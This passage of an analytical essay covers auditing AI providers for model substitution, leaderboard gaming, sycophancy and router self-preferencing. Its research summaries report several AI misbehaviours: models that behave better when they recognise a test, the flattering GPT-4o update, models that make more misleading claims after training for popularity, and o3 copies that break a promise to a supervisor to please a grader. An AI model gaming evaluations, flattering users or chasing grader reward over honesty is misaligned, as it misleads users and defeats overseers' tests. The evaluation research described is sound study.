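If the provider swaps 10% of requests, the substitute gives a telltale answer 40% of the time, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the swapping, *m* is 3.0/0.04, or 75 requests. If the real model gives such an answer once in 10,000 requests, the auditor would wrongly flag an honest provider less than 1% of the time.

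Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried a related test on mixtures of real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. Using 80 requests, they detected when 30% of the answers came from a substitute model 85% of the time on average, and wrongly flagged honest service 1.7% of the time. The 85% average leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart. Some of these pairs were closely related models, which a provider would probably choose from if it wanted the substitution to go unnoticed.

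### Audits from 2024 to 2026

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave each provider and a trusted copy of the model the same 20 to 25 prompts and collected about ten ordinary text answers per prompt from each. They then measured how often two answers had the same character in the same position. If answers from the same source match much more often than answers from different sources, the two sources are probably running different models, or the same model differently. An auditor can check whether the difference is due to chance by shuffling the answers between the sources many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

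In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (each is one provider's service for one model) covering four of Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Together's endpoints passed and all of Perplexity's failed, including one that was about as far from the original model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together, though the company didn't learn of the research before publication.

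A difference doesn't prove that the service was worse. On programming tasks, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is hard to detect when a provider serves a compressed model in place of the original. Programs trained to tell the two apart by their text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test also usually missed compression on smaller models. Asking a model for its name did not help either, because a compressed model still gives the right name and a provider can instruct any model to give a false one.

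In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They audited eight models at each of three popular resellers, and in 11 of the 24 cases the answers matched another model better than the advertised one.

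In a trial with known models, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, chance would explain about one of the 11 failures. Some individual matches are still doubtful. The method identified two resellers' GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, which is very unlikely for a model that small. The resellers may have mixed several models, or the method may have picked the wrong one. The results cover only three resellers, so they don't show how common the problem is among the rest.

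More established services have had problems too. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) studied ten commercial gateways, which give access to many models through one connection, and found downgraded models and pricing deviations.

The most practical of these tests, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026), measures how unlikely each answer is under a trusted copy of the advertised model. A provider's settings tend to make all its answers more or less likely together, while a swapped model produces a few that are much less likely than the rest. The test therefore adjusts for the overall shift and counts the answers that remain very unlikely.

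With 200 requests, API-TAIL detected a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. It wrongly flagged the 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time, and usually far less. After the researchers adjusted two earlier tests to tolerate honest settings, those tests detected none of the 10% swaps on short answers. But in one combination where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, API-TAIL almost never detected it. Running the test also requires a copy of the model, so customers can't use it on closed models.

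### Deceit, compression, settings and faults

All these tests detect differences, most of which have causes other than a secret swap. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of providers selling the same open-weight model and could tell 14 pairs apart. They attribute the differences to compression and low-level software. A compressed model can be a fair product if the provider discloses the compression and charges less.

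Settings also affect test results. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B runs its own service with a setting that discourages repetition. When Mei and colleagues left such settings out of their definition of honest service, their test flagged the developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. They also flagged one provider in most audits because the provider adds its own instructions to every request, a practice it openly documents.

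Settings can seriously impair performance even when the reseller serves the right model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a medical exam through Google's official service but about 37% through each of the three resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited. Its fingerprint matched all three times, which indicates that the resellers had not swapped the model. The researchers' best guess is that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasons before it answers, which saves money. Customers who paid for the full service would still have good reason to complain.

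The clearest evidence of faults comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models. Customers reported that some providers' versions were bad at using tools, so Moonshot AI sent 4,000 requests to each provider and checked whether the tool calls had the required format. The table, from its *K2 Vendor Verifier* (November 2025), shows the share of tool calls that did.

| Source | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
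|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |

The last two rows are free programs for running models, so nobody was saving money by cheating. Since these programs did about as badly as the weaker companies on K2 0905, faulty software probably explains much of the companies' poor results too. Moonshot's own service also corrected the labels on earlier tool calls before passing them to the model, which other providers may not have known to do. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tried to match Moonshot's results by debugging the software.

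Formatting faults can't explain everything in the data. The provider Nebius's version of K2 0905 made 644 tool calls, while Moonshot's made 1,274. Either wrong settings or a different model could have caused the difference, and the count alone isn't enough to determine which.

A company choosing a provider doesn't need to know why a model gives users worse answers than it gave in testing. It can move its work elsewhere and leave accusations to people with better evidence. People who run a public leaderboard have to be more careful, because they could ruin an honest provider by accusing it of fraud over a software fault.

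### Remedies and what they miss

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If a leaderboard ran each open-weight entry itself and published the checksum, anyone who downloaded the model could check whether it was the version tested. This would have exposed the Maverick mismatch immediately. It wouldn't help customers who buy access from a provider, because they never see the file, and the provider can quote the right checksum while running something else. A matching checksum also doesn't show whether the model is running with bad settings.

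Reference tests check the service itself. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how Moonshot expanded its tool-call test into six checks, which cover settings, images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers expose compression damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so that they can fix faults before customers use them, and it plans to rank the results publicly.

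Moonshot competes with the providers it ranks, but outsiders can run most of the checks. The bigger weakness is that the questions are published, so providers can study them. Cai and colleagues describe the closest equivalent to BMW's trick, in which a provider could recognise known test questions, send them to the real model and use a cheaper one for everybody else.

Buying access anonymously makes cloaking harder. An auditor can use an ordinary account and spread requests that resemble normal work over several weeks. A provider could easily spot repeated requests for random digits, but *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and API-TAIL use natural-looking prompts and need only one answer to each. API-TAIL's 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, so a weekly audit of one endpoint would cost about $8 a year, plus a few minutes of computing each time. The auditor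 should repeat a failed test before acting on it. At a false alarm rate of 6.9%, an honest provider would fail twice in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Anonymous audits still miss rare swaps and close substitutes, and a provider could treat its largest customers differently from a small new account.

In hardware attestation, a secure part of the provider's chips signs a statement of what software and model it has loaded. Cai and colleagues consider this a promising way to prove which model is running, but it needs suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation. The signature also has to cover each answer, or the provider could run the right model on one machine and send most requests to another. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* warns that when a customer buys through a router, the router can read requests and rewrite answers. A model that the provider had set up badly would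 also still pass attestation.

Providers can cooperate with less effort by sharing the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) uses a shared seed to check a provider's outputs against a trusted copy of the model. The checker can then compare particular answers, whereas the tests above compare only overall patterns. The checker still needs that copy, and a provider that wants to cheat can refuse to take part.

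The payment rule from Cao and colleagues, which rewards good service with more work, needs no proof of identity. In the long run, it guarantees customers roughly what the second-best provider could offer, and they prove that no rule can guarantee substantially more. A provider may still gain by cheating, but the gain per request shrinks towards zero as the number of requests grows, so a customer with only a few hundred requests gets little protection. The rule also does not identify who cheated. If every provider compresses the model heavily, the second-best offer is a heavily compressed model.

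For most companies, regular anonymous tests based on their own past work are probably the best place to start, because companies can run them without anyone's permission and they also reveal faults. Attestation is worth paying for when a wrong answer could do real harm.

### Several models under one name

A leaderboard entry can be a combination of models, like the routers that Frick and colleagues entered on Chatbot Arena. Such an entry is honest if its developer describes it as a router. But its quality depends on how it divides requests among the models, and the developer can change that at any time without changing the models.

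Suppose a developer sends every request to a model rated 1450 while Arena is testing its entry. After the ranking appears, the developer starts sending a random half of the requests to a cheaper model rated 1350. Against an opponent rated 1400, the first model wins 57% of comparisons and the second wins 43%, so the service now wins 50% overall. It therefore performs like a model rated 1400, although the leaderboard shows 1450.

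There is no public evidence that anyone has done this on Arena. Swap tests would be a poor way to look for it because they would also flag honest routers. Requiring developers to declare combined entries, and retesting those entries from ordinary accounts after release, would work better. When responses name the model that produced them, as those from OpenRouter's coding router do, customers can see when the mixture changes, provided the names are accurate.

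### Models that recognise tests

A model could behave differently in a test even if nobody swaps it for another model. If something in a request suggests an evaluation, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format, the model may respond more carefully than it would in ordinary work. This could happen without the developer intending it. Checksums and attestation would not detect this, because users get exactly the same model the tester had.

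Testers can look for this by adapting the method of fetching a page twice. They write each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like a customer's request, and compare the results. Suppose an agent takes unauthorised actions in 2% of 400 tasks that look like tests and in 6% of 400 that look like real work. The 4-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

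The two versions have to be equally difficult and equally tempting, which is hard to arrange. A realistic version may contain more files and more opportunities to do something unauthorised, and that alone could produce a difference in behaviour. The method can also miss cloaking completely, because a model that recognises both versions as tests will behave equally well in both.

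## Content farms and models tuned to please

Cloaking requires two versions of a product, one for the judge and one for users. It is simpler to give everyone the version the judge prefers. An auditor who compares the tested product with the delivered one will find no difference, even if the product harms users.

### Articles written for queries

Around 2010, content farms such as Demand Media published huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people were typing into search engines. The New York Times (2011) called the articles "sometimes mindless" and reported that they had recently reached the top of Google's results. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gave eHow, Demand Media's best-known site, as an example.

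A site funded by advertising earns money when a visitor arrives, whether or not the article helps. Suppose the top result for a query gets 1,000 visitors a month, worth $10 in advertising. An expert's article costs $300 and takes 30 months to pay for itself. A $15 article that ranks as well takes six weeks, and for $300 the publisher can buy 20 of them, each for a different query.

Content farm articles were hard to classify as spam. Somebody had written them on the right subject, so they contained the right words, and a thin article on an obscure question may be better than nothing. They did harm when they pushed better pages down in the search results.

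### Panda

In February 2011, Google changed its ranking to demote sites that added little for users or copied from others. The change followed what The San Jose Mercury News' *Google alters search to fight spam* (2011) described as "stinging criticism" of Google's results. Later known as Panda, the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). It applied only in the United States at first.

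Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts of Google told Wired in March 2011 that the company had started by showing pages to outside testers and asking questions such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card. Google then built a classifier, a program that sorts sites into groups, to reproduce the testers' judgments from features that software can measure. The testers had seen the pages, whereas a searcher who clicks on a result has seen only a title and a few lines of text. But the classifier still relied on measurable features, so a publisher could try to copy those of a trusted site without becoming trustworthy.

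In April, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide. It also began to use data on which sites users had blocked, in some cases where it was very confident. These new signals affected about 2% of US queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm goes global, incorporates user feedback* (2011). Panda reached other languages in August and typically affected 6–9% of queries there, as Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reports.

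Some owners complained that Panda had hit them unfairly. 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* mentions smaller sites, some with a lot of advertising, whose pages had dropped in the results or disappeared. Google responded with guidance on what makes a good site and said its evaluation data showed better results across the board. That may well be true even if many of the complaints were justified. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites are content farms, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It demotes 90 farms and 45 honest sites, so searchers are better off overall even though a third of the demoted sites did nothing wrong.

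### Correcting votes for style

People who vote on Chatbot Arena read both answers first, so they have more information than someone choosing a search result. They still often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and may judge it by things they can see, such as its length, layout and warmth of tone. Long, heavily formatted answers probably helped the chat version of Llama 4 Maverick win votes.

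Arena's style correction deals with this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With a term for length alone, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub> − *b*·*x*)/400</sup>)

Here *x* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, and *b* is the number of rating points that length is worth. A computer estimates *b* and the ratings together from the votes.

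Suppose A wins 52.2% of comparisons when the answers are equally long, a lead of 15 points. When A writes 600 words and B writes 300, A wins 55%, a lead of 35 points, so the extra length is worth 20 points. Here *x* is 300/900, or one third, so *b* is 20 divided by one third, or 60.

- Lead without correction, if A's answers are always twice as long: 35 points
- Lead with correction: 15 points

Headings, bold text and lists can have terms of their own.

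The correction can be unfair to a model whose longer answers are better. For example, a recipe with quantities is longer and more useful than one without. Since *b* is an average over all requests, the correction subtracts the same number of points from a complete recipe as from a padded reply to a yes-or-no question.

It also misses any style that nobody has measured, such as flattery, which terms for length and formatting don't correct for. Arena could add a term for flattery if software could detect it reliably, but even that might not be enough. If one model flatters in every answer and its rivals never do, nobody can tell from the votes how much of its rating comes from flattery, because voters never see that model without it.

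Style correction is still worthwhile because it removes much of the reward for padding. But developers can also train models directly on users' reactions, and no leaderboard corrects for that.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

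OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

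In a hypothetical example, the main training signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' reactions score them 0.5 and 0.8. Two changes each move a quarter of the total weight from the main signal to users' reactions. Either change alone leaves the honest answer with the higher combined score, but both together give the flattering answer the higher score.

| Weight on users' reactions | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
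|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% (one change) | 0.725 | 0.65 |
| 50% (both changes) | 0.65 | 0.70 |

With either change alone, training still favours honesty. With both, it favours flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results generally looked good on standard tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, but no release test measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

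The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked the answers. A larger trial would therefore not have helped. The expert testers noticed the problem because they judged the model by a different standard.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

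That should help, since bad advice often takes weeks to go wrong. But a person who enjoys flattery may stay satisfied for years, so long-term satisfaction can't replace the expert testers.

There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to fool anyone with this update. The company used its customers' approval as a stand-in for their interests, and the model got better at winning approval than at serving those interests.

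### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes models less honest. The study trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, writing campaign statements for candidates and writing social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different biographies, who each read two messages, gave their thoughts and chose one.

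El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains only on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. After training, they used GPT-4o to check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback.

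| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

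Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one sales pitch, for example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, but the product description didn't mention silicone.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise also amounts to only about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it found the same rate before and after training. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen on social media, where misleading posts rose from about 17 to 49.

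El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models gained about as much popularity as with the first audience, or more. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18% on average, but disinformation in the election task didn't change on average. The effect of training for popularity on a model's honesty therefore depends partly on the audience, and in some cases the models gained popularity without making more false claims.

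El and Zou also tested one trained model on real people. Asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, people chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated audience predicted first impressions. But these people never received a product, so they couldn't discover that a watch case described as silicone was made of something else, and return it. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented facts because they have outside knowledge.

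A simulated audience is more realistic when the buyer is an AI agent. Like the audience in this experiment, an agent choosing a tool is a language model reading a sales pitch, and it may have no way to check the claims.

### How an unrewarded trait spreads

The false claims may have spread because the audience liked them, or because they happened to appear in pitches that it liked for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the second possibility with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

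*T*<sub>after</sub> − *T*<sub>before</sub> = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *T* is the share of answers that have it. A training step multiplies an answer's probability by ω (omega). Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. This form of the equation applies when each answer's trait stays fixed and only its probability changes.

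Suppose a reward signal is higher for complete answers and doesn't depend on tone. Half of a model's answers are complete, and 60% of those are flattering, compared with 40% of the incomplete ones. One training step multiplies the probability of each complete answer by 1.2 and that of each incomplete answer by 0.8.

- Flattering answers before: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%
- Flattering answers after: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

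Flattery rises by 2 points even though nothing rewarded it. If training continued until every answer was complete, 60% would be flattering. A developer that saw this could break the link between completeness and flattery by adding training examples that are complete but not flattering. This would work better than looking for a signal that rewarded flattery, since no such signal exists.

### Pleasing a grader

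Much of today's training uses a grader, an automated process that scores a model's answers, for example by running tests on a program the model has written. These scores change the model directly, whereas customers' choices affect it only if the developer reacts to them. But customers use the product after choosing it, which a grader does not, and they can complain or leave when it fails. By training on thumbs-up data, OpenAI turned its customers into something like a grader and lost the benefit of their later experience.

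A model that has had a lot of this training may learn to work out what a grader will reward and provide it, regardless of what users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what users want.

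The researchers, most of them from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style it believes graders prefer, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

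The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks, a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They then applied it to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later copies sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 coding tests. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

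In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late copy was more honest than the other copy when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but far less honest when it believed the reverse. A buyer who saw only a test that plainly rewarded honesty would choose the late copy, and might then use it for work where nothing seems to reward honesty.

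These copies of o3 were not the version OpenAI sold, and the effect varies between models. Højmark and colleagues also measured how far coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the shift was 33 points, and it rose to 86 after training that taught the model to cheat on tests. In Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points and rose to 15 after similar training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. But along with the low figure for Kimi, it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce strong reward-seeking.

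One possible explanation is how varied the training was. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind earns a reward on 1% of tasks, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward could earn one on all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could help test the argument about varied training.

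If that argument is right, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the quirks of one test could create a new problem. Training the model on a wider range of tasks should remove the narrow trick, but it could also teach the model to look for whatever each new grader rewards. The developer could check for this by repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment before release. Outsiders could do the same with open-weight models, but they would need the developer's help with most closed models.

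## GitHub Copilot's Auto mode and selectors with a stake in the choice

A company that runs a selector can bend the choice more easily than any developer, because it writes the rules. It may earn more from some choices than from others, or own some of the candidates. A developer who games the system has to change the signal. The selector's owner can leave the signal alone and add a bonus for favoured models, *f*, before comparing the totals:

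*s* = *q* + *g* + *n* + *f*

A bonus of 15 rating points changes the choice only when a favoured model is less than 15 points behind, so each customer loses little and few would notice.

### Paid results in search

Sergey Brin and Larry Page described this problem in 1998, in the paper that introduced Google. They expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over searchers. In their prototype, the top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone use distracts drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

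Brin and Page worried more about hidden payments. The search engine OpenText had reportedly sold places at the top of its results, so users could not tell which sites had earned their rank. Brin and Page also imagined a search engine that added a little to the scores of friendly companies and subtracted a little from competitors' scores, which they expected to be very hard to detect.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, dealt with the payments through labelling. In June 2002, after a complaint from the campaign group Commercial Alert, its staff wrote to search engine companies, recommending that they clearly separate results with paid positions from the rest and clearly explain paid inclusion, in which a site pays to be in the index. In June 2013 the staff wrote again, to 24 companies, because the labels had become harder to see. This time the staff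 asked for a noticeable border or shading, along with a plainly worded label, and said that a search engine that reads its results aloud should identify the paid ones aloud too.

A router returns one answer, so it has no list in which to mark a paid entry. The closest equivalent would be a note with the answer that names the model and discloses any payment for choosing it. No router is publicly known to sell placement, but several routers' operators have other stakes in which model is chosen. The FTC's letters did not cover a similar case, in which a search engine favors its owner's products.

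### Google Shopping

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for that kind of preference, finding that it had abused its dominance in web search by favoring its own price comparison service. Google showed that service in a box at or near the top of the results and did not subject it to the algorithms, including Panda, that tended to push rival comparison sites down in the ordinary results. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page.

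A rule against thin, copied pages can be reasonable. Many comparison sites consist largely of other shops' product listings, but the same could be said of Google's service. The Commission showed that Google applied the rule to its rivals and exempted itself, and that this moved a lot of traffic, so its case rested on more than Google's service appearing first.

The Commission ordered Google to treat rivals equally, and Google responded by letting them bid for places in the box. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024, almost 14 years after the investigation began. The Court of Justice added that a dominant company breaks the law by treating its own products better only if the circumstances show that it departed from normal competition.

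### How Copilot's Auto mode chooses

GitHub Copilot raises a similar question because Microsoft owns GitHub and holds a stake in OpenAI. Copilot offers Microsoft's own coding models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes the two systems behind Auto. One tracks each model's availability, utilization, speed, error rate and cost. The other, a routing model called HyDRA, estimates how much reasoning, code complexity, debugging and tool use a request involves. It then finds the models that are good enough for the request and picks the best fit among them. GitHub trained HyDRA on pairs of answers from a weaker and a stronger model so it would learn when the stronger one helps. In GitHub's own tests with a pool of five models, one setting beat Claude Sonnet while saving 12.9%, and another saved 72.5%.

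Auto chooses a model after the first message and normally keeps it until Copilot summarises the conversation to save space. This avoids the switching costs described earlier, but it also means a biased first choice could affect a long stretch of work.

Bias could also enter through the measurements of availability. Microsoft decides how many machines run its own models, so it could keep plenty of spare capacity for them while outside models were busy. Auto would then lean towards Microsoft's models even if HyDRA were neutral. There is no evidence that Microsoft does this, and routing around a busy model spares customers a wait.

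In June, GitHub made Auto the only option on its Free and Student plans, according to *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026). At the same time, it removed the "Preview" label from Microsoft's models, saying users no longer needed it to guide their decisions. Users can still see which model answered by hovering over a response in Copilot Chat, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*. This disclosure is less prominent than the labels the FTC asked for, and it appears only after the model has been chosen.

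### Michelin's audit

The most detailed outside look at Auto comes from the tyre maker Michelin, which stopped using it as the default in September 2026. *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default* (Masseboeuf, 2026) describes three days of tests with about 700 requests. New chats there now start with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two cheapest models Michelin offers its staff.

Masseboeuf treated Auto as a black box and changed one thing at a time. He sent the same sentences on different days and from different environments, and varied their wording and language. He also ran scripted seven-turn conversations, and sent one request every hour for a day and a night to see whether the choice changed with the time of day.

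For the third kind of test, he used six small programming tasks whose results a script could check. They included fixing a server error, a memory leak and a security hole in a database query. He ran each task three times each on Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Auto, for 54 runs in total.

Copilot's command-line tool records every Auto decision in a log on the user's computer, and 644 of the requests left a record. Each record gives the chosen model and four scores between 0 and 1, for reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use. The reasoning score sets the price band from which Auto picks a model. GitHub's software also defines more informative fields, such as the router's confidence, but none appeared in the log.

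Michelin had enabled eleven models and disabled sixteen. Auto used six of the enabled models and none of the disabled ones. A router designed to select for value will skip any model that costs more than an equally good one, so this narrow selection is not a sign of favouritism.

The checked tasks are the most useful part of the design because they measure what the customer got. But with only 18 runs per setting, they could show a large difference in success rate between Auto and Luna, not one of 5 points. If a setting succeeds 80% of the time, its measured rate has a standard error of about 9 points, or more if repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. Costs were easier to compare because Masseboeuf had an exact bill for each single request.

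Auto's 10% discount gave customers a reason to leave it on, but whether it saves them money depends on which models Auto picks. A customer who would otherwise use Luna saves only if Auto's average choice, before the discount, costs less than about 11% more than Luna (1/0.9 = 1.11). If Luna costs 2 cents a request and Auto sends one request in 20 to a model that costs 20 cents and the rest to Luna, the average is 2.9 cents, or 2.6 cents after the discount.

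A default is also easier to change than a router. Michelin's programmers can pick a stronger model when they need one, though some will forget to switch back. An AT&T engineer told GitHub that his colleagues used to do this. Michelin's measurements are of Auto as it was in early September, before GitHub added three tiers that let customers trade cost against quality.

### What one log entry can show

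In the first record of Masseboeuf's campaign, Auto sent the request to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a Microsoft model, and the log listed no other candidate, which initially looks suspicious.

But the request was trivial, with a reasoning score of 0.159 and the other three scores below 0.03. A good router should send such a request to a cheap, fast model, and Microsoft's model is designed to be cheap and fast. The log doesn't show why the other models were no longer candidates. It would look the same whether they were too expensive, overloaded, or excluded by the router because of who made them.

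Microsoft also has evidence that supports sending some of the work to its own models. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that programmers accepted code from MAI-Code-1-Flash about 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's median token use was 10% lower.

This comparison would be convincing if Copilot had assigned requests to the three models at random, which Microsoft AI doesn't say. Suppose programmers accept 90% of suggestions on easy requests and 60% on hard ones, whichever model writes them. If three-quarters of the Microsoft model's requests are easy, compared with half of its rival's, the acceptance rates are:

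- Microsoft's model: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%
- Rival: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

The Microsoft model's rate is 10% higher, though the two models are equally good. A router that sends easy work to its owner's model can therefore produce figures that seem to justify sending that model more work.

Microsoft trains its models inside Copilot and Excel, with the same tools and tests that the products use. This gives it a real advantage over rivals, who can't do the same because they don't own the products. The training is improvement in the sense used earlier, and customers benefit if it makes the models better at the work.

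Microsoft also has a strong reason to use its own models. Its Excel model runs on older chips, which significantly lowers costs, and Microsoft AI says users find it as good as GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's models were handling tens of thousands of Excel and Outlook prompts a week, still a small part of its total. In a post quoted in ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described refining the models until they reach "the right quality-cost target".

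Kilo's *Microsoft’s MAI Routing Is a Signal for How Model Selection Settles* describes the method as sending each request to the cheapest model above a quality floor. Kilo sells a competing router and was interpreting Nadella's post, so its account may not be exact. If it is roughly right, the choice of model depends heavily on where Microsoft sets the floor. Suppose Microsoft's model succeeds on 83% of a type of task, and a slightly more expensive rival on 86%. Microsoft's model would get all of that work if the floor were 80%, but none if it were 85%. Either floor could be reasonable, so Microsoft could favour its own models without writing a rule that mentions them.

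The newest version of Copilot's router shows that Microsoft gives some work to other companies' models. Copilot Fusion, released on October 28, 2026, can have one model draft an answer and another check it. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) tested its highest setting, which came within two points of Claude Code running Opus 5.5, at $5.59 per task instead of $11.42. The models named in the article are all from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weaker evidence about everyday requests, where Microsoft's small models compete. Microsoft has since begun competing for harder work too. On November 17, GitHub (2026) added MAI Code 2, which it recommends for deep debugging and changes that span many files.

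### A test for self-preferencing

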